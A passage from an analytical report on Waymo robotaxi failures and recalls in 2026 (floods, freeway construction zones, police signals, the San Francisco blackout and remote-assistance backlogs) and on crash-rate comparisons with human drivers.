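A month later, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. At least one Waymo car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. Another drove Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, through several flooded roads before leaving her stranded. Waymo paused service in six southern cities. Limits based on forecasts and maps can keep cars away from places that often flood, but can fail if water collects early or somewhere unexpected.

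The next serious trouble was in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when the city centre received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo monitored the storm for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road, and suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five cars stuck on flooded streets.

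One of them stopped at the corner of Oak and Cole Streets, in the lane with the shallowest water, and blocked traffic. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car stopped at a flooded intersection and that Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. The service resumed the next day.

The San Antonio car failed to stop when it should have, while several San Francisco cars stopped where they obstructed other people. The news reports don't establish whether the software stopped the San Francisco cars or the water disabled them. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes a second car, on Bayshore Boulevard, as disabled. If the software did stop some of the cars, this could mean that Waymo had made them more cautious around water.

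It is also unclear how much of the driving software had changed since April. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its software after the San Antonio event, but the May filing lists only operating limits and map changes. Waymo later told AccuWeather that it was adding software safeguards.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November as another storm approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, and the mayor was also urging people to avoid unnecessary travel. Suspending service routinely would be costly in a place where bad weather lasts for months. Waymo launched in Denver in September and is still testing its cars in snow.

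### Freeway roadworks

The first roadworks incidents happened in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that were on the road authorities' schedule. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made the cars better at recognising closures, and then lifted the restrictions.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction, this time by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo car that month, told CBS News that it sped up through a construction zone while police chased it. Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May.

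The 13 entries come from only three days. Because the cars share the same software, a single closure that it misinterprets can produce five or seven incidents within hours. The number of entries is therefore larger than the number of different situations the software misinterpreted.

According to the amended filing that NHTSA published in July, Waymo's remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car down when it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in such zones and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

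The problem recurred in the autumn. Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to get round the patrol cars during the traffic break described earlier.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that the Burlingame incident occurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The department will consider lifting the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles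 and other roadway situations. Meanwhile, Waymo can keep testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states and filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November. It was still working on the remedy the next day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Its cars were still off California's freeways on 23 November.

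The problem may have returned because the June software didn't adequately fix the cause of the spring incidents. The autumn incidents may instead have had a new cause, in which case the software may have worked as Waymo designed it but covered too few kinds of closure. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances", which makes a new cause more likely, but the public descriptions are too brief to settle the question.

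### Police directing traffic

In the collision of 8 May 2026, an officer had stopped the car, but it moved off after passing traffic hid the officer from it. It hit a vehicle that had come out from behind a large obstruction. A person at the scene might have known or guessed that the officer was still there and that a vehicle was coming.

AutoSpies suggests that the car "apparently forgot" the instruction, but the published description doesn't explain how the software stores instructions. The software may have kept no record of the signal, or it may have dropped the record when the cameras no longer detected the signal. In either case, the car acted as if the instruction lasted only while the officer was in view.

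Engineers fixing this problem have to decide how long the car should follow such an instruction. If the car waits until an officer waves it on, it could block the intersection after the officer has left. If the instruction expires after a few seconds, the same collision could happen again behind a longer line of traffic. Human drivers handle this partly by working out why the officer is there.

Waymo started installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the collision. It filed the recall less than two weeks later, so too little time has passed to judge the repair.

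The traffic break happened on the day Waymo finished this update. The police gave that instruction from moving patrol cars on a freeway, so a better response to hand signals at intersections wouldn't necessarily help a car understand it.

Police can sometimes solve the problem without better software, by driving the car themselves. After a shooting in Austin, a driverless car blocked an ambulance. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that within a minute and a half of arriving, a police officer got in and drove the car into a nearby parking garage. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs the advocacy group Farm & City, pointed out that four years earlier there was no arrangement for officers to move such cars.

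### Uber and other operators

The best-known early case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her at night as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. A human operator was in the car to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognize that she was crossing in front of the car. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

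The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The crash therefore resulted from failures across the whole test programme, as well as from software that couldn't handle a person where it didn't expect one.

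On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor in the city. The robotaxi braked but also hit her, and its software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, which is reasonable after many collisions, but it dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a crash.

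Zoox, which Amazon owns, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the centre line near intersections or stop in front of oncoming traffic. Intersections are common in city driving, so not every robotaxi failure involves a rare situation.

Tesla's record is harder to assess. NHTSA opened an investigation into its Cybercab robotaxi one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An investigation can close without finding a defect.

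### Familiar dangers in new arrangements

Ordinary driving lessons cover school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers, and Waymo's engineers had clearly thought about them. The cars already had special behaviour for buses, could detect floodwater, and obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Waymo's published collection of rare events, described earlier, also includes scenes of people in uniform directing traffic.

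The failures came from particular combinations of circumstances. In one, a rule about giving way to buses conflicted with the rule about stopping for them. In another, an officer's order still applied after the car could no longer see the officer. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed a similar case. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports that two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart, in what the company called a "rare scenario". Waymo said at the time that a tow truck had been pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and that its software had mispredicted where the pickup would go.

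This resembles Koopman's example of the two stop signs on poles, in which every object is familiar but the right action depends on how the objects are arranged. It gives less support to the idea that robotaxis fail mainly because they encounter things nobody has imagined. An engineer could have listed "school bus" and "officer directing traffic" as test categories years ago and still missed these cases, because each category covers so many different arrangements.

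Li and colleagues count a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. By that test, the Austin case of 12 January was new, because the November repair had nothing to do with remote staff. The traffic break was probably new as well. For most of the later school bus violations, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell yet, because the recall query is meant to find their causes.

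A broader fix might cover several situations at once, such as a rule that an order to stop remains in force until something clearly cancels it. That rule could apply both to the bus whose stop arm is still out and to the officer hidden by traffic. However, more cars would wait when they should go, and stopped cars also cause trouble, as they did at the flooded intersections in San Francisco.

Some repairs do seem to last. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after at least seven low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo had updated the cars by the end of 2024, and none of its five recalls since then concerns such barriers. A chain across a driveway is easier to handle than a police officer, though, because the car only has to detect and avoid it.

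### Missing encounters and uneven reports

Case reports record failures but rarely the number of times a car handled the same situation correctly. If Waymo's cars in Austin met ten stopped school buses on each of 70 school days in autumn 2025, the 20 violations the district had counted by 5 December would mean that the cars mishandled about 3% of these encounters. If they met 200 buses a day, the share would be about 0.14%. The first rate would be alarming, but the second might be lower than human drivers' rate on the same streets.

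Total mileage is a poor substitute for the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, but most of those miles involved no school bus. Dividing violations by total miles would make the cars look better in a city where they seldom drive during school hours, even if they illegally passed every stopped school bus they met there.

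The chance that a failure becomes public also varies from place to place. The bus that the Waymo car passed on 12 January had several exterior cameras, including some that film drivers who ignore the stop arm. A district without such cameras would record fewer violations by the same cars. A television station's video prompted NHTSA's first school bus investigation, whereas a crash report prompted its investigation of the collision with a child in Santa Monica. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report certain crashes, but a car can pass a bus illegally without causing a crash.

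Some of the later increase in reports could also come from closer attention, since school officials, reporters and passengers had more reason to look for violations and report them after the Atlanta video. The fleet was growing as well, from 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall to 4,488 in the recalls of November 2026, which would produce more incidents even if each car drove as well as before.

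Differences in fleet size also make recall counts a misleading way to compare companies. Waymo has many times more cars than Zoox and drives in more cities, so it encounters more buses, floods and roadworks. It has also filed recalls for incidents without injuries. A company that fixed similar faults without filing recalls, or whose cars avoided freeways, would have fewer recalls without having better software.

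The explanations in the filings come mostly from Waymo. Its engineers can replay a drive with the cones removed or the old software installed, as researchers do in a simulator, but outsiders can't check the result. The record would be far more informative if Waymo published, for each software release, how many stopped school buses and freeway closures its cars encountered and how many they mishandled.

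## When the vehicle stops and asks: fallbacks and remote staff under strain

Most of the failures in Waymo's recall filings involved cars that kept moving when they should have stopped or waited. A robotaxi can also fail by stopping, requesting help and then waiting too long for an answer. A stop is useful only if the software detects the need for one, the car stops somewhere harmless, and a person responds soon.

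### How software detects that it is out of its depth

The simplest warning sign is a low confidence score. A network that classifies objects gives each category a raw score z, then converts the raw scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

K is the number of categories and p_k is the share for category k. A basic detector raises an alarm if the largest share is below a threshold τ:

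alarm if max p_k < τ

Suppose the categories are truck, car and bus, and the threshold is 90%. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the detector raises an alarm because the highest share is below the threshold. Raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give truck a share of about 99%, so the detector doesn't raise an alarm.

This rule doesn't catch confident errors. The shares always add up to 100%, with nothing left over for "none of these", and they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 therefore produce the same top share of 99% as 6, 1 and 0, even if the network found little evidence for any category. A carnival float with a long flat side could pass as a truck with 99% confidence. Training makes this worse by rewarding the network for pushing the right answer's share ever closer to 100%.

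Schmidt and colleagues discuss detectors that measure how far a reading lies from the training examples. These detectors are more likely to detect the float, but they do worse when every object looks ordinary and only the situation is unusual.

Engineers can also compare the predictions of several networks that started training from different random settings. The predictions tend to agree on familiar scenes, because the training examples determined them, but often diverge on unfamiliar ones. If five networks' predictions of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds are spread over 3 metres rather than 20 cm, the vehicle has a reason to slow down. This check can miss errors that networks with similar training share. All four of the stronger models in Fail2Drive failed at the wall across the road, so comparing them might not have revealed a problem.

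The trade-off between misses and false alarms can be steep. Imagine a detector that checks a million scenes, of which 100 are truly unfamiliar.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes caught | Unfamiliar scenes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | About 1,000 |
| Strict | 95 | 5 | About 10,000 |

The strict setting detects 25 more unfamiliar scenes than the lenient one but raises about 9,000 more false alarms. Even with the lenient setting, most alarms are false because unfamiliar scenes are rare. If each alarm makes the car stop or send a request to remote staff, the threshold also determines how many staff the operator needs.

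### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers use the term minimal risk condition for the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven US companies about their remote staff. Several said their cars typically pull over if they can't reach staff in time, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Pulling over is harder for a car than stopping in its lane, because it has to find a free space and cross any traffic in between, perhaps with the same faulty picture of the scene that caused the trouble. Stopping in the lane requires little more than braking, but it can leave the car on a freeway or in the path of a fire engine. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a climate campaigner, mentions a video of a Waymo car stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego.

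SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition sets no lower limit on how safe the stop must be, and Smith argues for adding one in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4.

In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the fallback added to the harm because the car dragged the pedestrian as it pulled over. A low-confidence alarm would not have helped if the software was confident it had detected a side impact. A rule to stay put after any collision until a person has checked the camera images might have helped, but it would leave cars blocking the road after every minor bump. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of a cover-up, according to Occupy SF's *‘Stuck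 and Confused’ Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*. Cruise eventually ceased operations.

### What remote staff do

A Waymo car's software starts the exchange by sending remote staff a specific request. An agent replies with advice, which the software can use or reject. Agents don't monitor cars continuously or drive them, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A separate Event Response Team, based in the United States, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Only this team could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The separation between advice and control is therefore less strict than the title of Waymo's post suggests.

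In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The total number of agents was probably closer to 300, because staffing one position around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, though some news reports gave 70 as the total.

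None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often staff step in, but Waymo's other figures can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Seventy agents on duty at all times work about 700,000 minutes a week, and the cars were driving more than four million miles a week. If each request takes a minute, the agents could have handled at most one about every six miles. The true rate could be far lower, since agents need spare time for busy periods.

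Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and those agents need a local driver's licence but not a US one.

Markey's office also worries about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Some research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. Latency matters if staff are driving, since a car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. When a stationary car is waiting for advice, a quarter of a second matters little compared with several minutes in a queue.

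Agents can also answer promptly and be wrong. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 after an agent gave it a wrong answer. That agent worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the error. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. In the DARPA finals, each of the top six teams made a major operator error while overseeing just one robot.

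The arrangement can work well for a single car. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* includes Waymo's account of an incident on 20 November 2026. In that account, a Phoenix police officer strung tape from a pole to his patrol car in front of an empty Waymo. The tape fell to the ground and the Waymo inched forward, then stopped when the officer signalled. He called Waymo's support line, and the car backed up and left by another street. The station, however, describes the video as showing the car driving through the tape and getting stuck in the intersection.

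### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a confirmation request first. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

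The cars coped fairly well at first. By evening they were meeting more dark signals and sending more requests, and some stood at intersections waiting for an answer, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At 4 p.m. the company was still telling journalists that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the messages suggest that Lurie didn't learn this straight away, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations Lurie had reported were clear.

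Waymo said it did not suspend service sooner because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and because Waymo's practice was to get passengers to their destinations first.

Waymo's data for the CPUC show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. City officials described these as stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. Some accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. If all the stoppages happened at dark signals, there was roughly one long stop for every four or five successful crossings. The real ratio was probably better, because some cars must have stopped behind other stalled vehicles.

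Three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). A Waymo spokesperson said the company knew of 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved and two that first responders had moved (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

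The surge of requests also slowed the telephone line that firefighters and dispatchers use to get a car moved, so people trying to clear a blocked street had to wait for the same overloaded organisation as the cars blocking it. The city's emergency department called the line 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

### How a queue of waiting cars grows

The real number of requests isn't public, but a hypothetical case shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars each send 10 requests an hour, and 40 agents each handle 60 an hour. The backlog begins to grow at a rate of

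800 × 10 − 40 × 60 = 5,600 requests an hour

If that continued, there would be more waiting requests than cars within nine minutes. It can't continue, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. With Q cars waiting, the growth rate falls to

10 × (800 − Q) − 2,400

which reaches zero when Q is 560. At that point 240 cars are moving and sending 2,400 requests an hour, exactly as many as the agents can answer. About 350 cars are at a standstill after six minutes, and almost all of the 560 after half an hour. Each stop then lasts 14 minutes on average.

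An increase in requests per car has a much larger effect at some request rates than at others. The next table uses the same 800 cars and 40 agents and varies only how often a moving car sends a request.

| Requests per hour of driving | Cars stopped at any moment | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 560 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 680 | 17 minutes |

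The agents keep up until requests pass about three an hour per car, and beyond that the queue of waiting cars grows quickly. An operator whose cars normally send two an hour each would see short waits every day and might not realise how close the system was to its limit.

This example is much harsher than the actual blackout, since it would produce more long stops in an hour than Waymo's cars made all day. It also leaves out the effect of stalled cars on traffic. A car can get its answer and still be blocked by another robotaxi, as Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a trapped car before they reach the one at the front of the jam. Smith suspects that companies manage these queues poorly, which can make delays grow far beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

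Smith wrote before Waymo gave its explanation, and he also considered whether the outage had cut the wireless links or the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account of a backlog fits his point about queues better than either of those explanations. A longer outage that disabled the mobile network would be worse, because even a large staff couldn't reach the cars.

### Why the requests came together

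Sharing a small staff among many cars makes sense if the cars run into trouble independently. If each of the 800 cars sent one request an hour at random, the agents would receive about 13 a minute and rarely more than 25. Forty agents would almost never fall behind. In a blackout, the cars' problems are no longer independent, because one event affects hundreds of cars in the same way. Since the cars run the same software, many of them send the same request.

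Averages from ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to whether an operator has enough staff for a bad day. Blackouts, earthquakes and storms are rare in any one city, but they put the greatest load on remote staff just when emergency services need clear streets. Human drivers also cause jams when traffic lights fail, and the failed signals were a main cause of San Francisco's gridlock that evening. But a human driver who is unsure at a dark junction doesn't have to wait for one of the 70 remote staff shared by the autonomous vehicles.

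The danger was foreseeable. According to Fortune (2025), San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of stalled robotaxis before the CPUC approved driverless services there.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. When they left, Waymo's cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur, which draws on the New York Times. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and that the jam trapped the city's shuttle buses.

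Some cars ran out of battery while they waited in the jam. Waymo's employees and the authorities took several hours to get in and remove them, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). At least two cars also drove over lit fireworks, but nobody was hurt. Trock reports that both caught fire, while Entrepreneur and The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) mention only one fire.

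Unlike the blackout, the fireworks were scheduled, so Waymo could have kept its cars away. The news reports don't mention a shortage of remote staff, and more staff couldn't have moved a car with an empty battery. In both events, one disturbance reached many cars at once. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said the cars sometimes travel in a long line, so when the first one can't determine how to proceed, those behind it stop too.

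Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches. That is relevant because the public hears mainly about events that go wrong. But the company didn't say how many cars were near those crowds or how many stalled.

### Repairs and their limits

Within days of the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In the hypothetical queue, a change like this that cut requests from ten an hour to two would remove the backlog with the same 40 agents. Keeping up with ten an hour would take about 115 agents, all constantly busy. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly said that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been able to proceed without confirmation.

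Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop could drive out against an officer's signal. The update also applies only to power cuts, so it would not have helped a car surrounded by crowds in July.

Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training, set up a way to put urgent problems first and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. It promised to keep a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, couldn't tell the supervisors how many people the company had added. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices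 directly into the cars' software, as the fire and emergency departments had both recommended.

### Proposals and the regulators' response

In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, both say they want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman argues that a company that handled a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Tying permit conditions to fleet size makes sense because several hundred stalled cars can close a district, while ten are only a nuisance.

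Smith goes further and calls for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed staff and retrieval crews, and a city that has come to depend on robotaxis. He wants local officials involved because they know the streets but have little authority over the cars. He also says that when police and firefighters move stalled cars, their work is a public subsidy to the industry. Each such delay takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to Cummings, cited in GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation.

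California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the CPUC both looked into the blackout, and the department said it was preparing rules on the safety and responsiveness of remote drivers. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, requires operators to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The deadline was 1 July 2026, three days before the Independence Day gridlock. The law also covers geofences, which are boundaries on a digital map that mark an emergency scene as off limits to the cars.

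Later that month, Lurie asked the state to make companies show, before deployment, that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic. San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from big events, GSMinfo reports. In July, a federal regulator rejected the industry's usual explanation, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". In Congress, Markey planned a bill on latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

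Reporting may be the most useful of these, since outsiders can't work out an operator's spare capacity without knowing how often its cars send requests. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages during the blackout, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this. According to Hatlestad, Waymo's filings with the CPUC still redact where cars stop away from the kerb and for how long.

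A company could supply the proof that Koopman wants with a drill. It could simulate several hundred cars sending requests at once, remove part of the staff or the mobile network, and count the cars that would stand in traffic for more than two minutes. The 30-second telephone rule is much easier to check, but a quick answer won't move a car if nobody is available to guide it or its battery is flat.

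## Crash statistics: how a safer record and repeated failures fit together

Waymo's cars have blocked emergency vehicles and passed stopped school buses, but they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Both can be true because a crash rate averages over all driving, most of it routine, and counts only events that end in a collision.

### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's safety page. On the same page, Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

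| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
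| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate, because they come from Waymo's rounded differences and percentages.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes depends on only about three events. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, so Waymo's advantage is clear but its size is less certain. The figure was 91% over nearly 100 million miles to mid-2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). Waymo reported 92% at 170 million miles, and the figure reached 94% at 220 million. This rise doesn't prove that the cars improved, because one more or one fewer serious crash now changes the figure by almost two percentage points.

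### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's researchers use the crash reports that a federal order requires from operators of automated vehicles. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was parked in a valid space, because police data don't count such vehicles. For human drivers, they use police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets.

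The human crash rates used for comparison with Waymo's are based on crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

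People also fail to report many crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's researchers in effect divide the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi service that does 70% of its driving in the centre needs a different benchmark:

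0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 crashes per million miles

The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane incidents of 2026 happened, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, that paper found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The newer figures use the same method and public crash reports, so outsiders can reproduce them.

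### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with underreporting differently. They read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' automated cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. After excluding incidents that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation in use, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

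Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on surface streets in the same areas.

rate ratio = 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32

That is a 68% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, with an interval of 68% to 89%.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers across all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. Geography may matter too, because the human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo hardly drove.

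The choice of benchmark has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's page lists 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. The correction for underreporting explains a factor of about 1.5, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from giving more weight to dense streets. Waymo's injury crash rate is still much lower than either benchmark, by 90% or 76%.

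The check isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that such descriptions can mislead. Data on the point of contact showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read only the descriptions counted seven. Human readers might make the same kind of mistake.

### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

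An empty car has no occupants to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymos that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang studied driverless cars from several companies and found that the more severe crashes caused an injury 66% of the time for human-driven vehicles, 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless vehicles in how often these crashes caused an injury.

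That percentage applies to the share of severe crashes that injure someone, not to the crash rate. Waymo points out that its airbags work whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of its safety advantage.

Jang also compared how often driverless cars rear-end another vehicle with how often they are rear-ended. For human drivers the two numbers are about equal. The driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one in 20 to one in four.

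Abrupt braking could produce such a ratio by causing more drivers to rear-end the cars. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the evidence is weak, but it gives no sign that Waymos are rear-ended more often.

### Which human drivers to compare with

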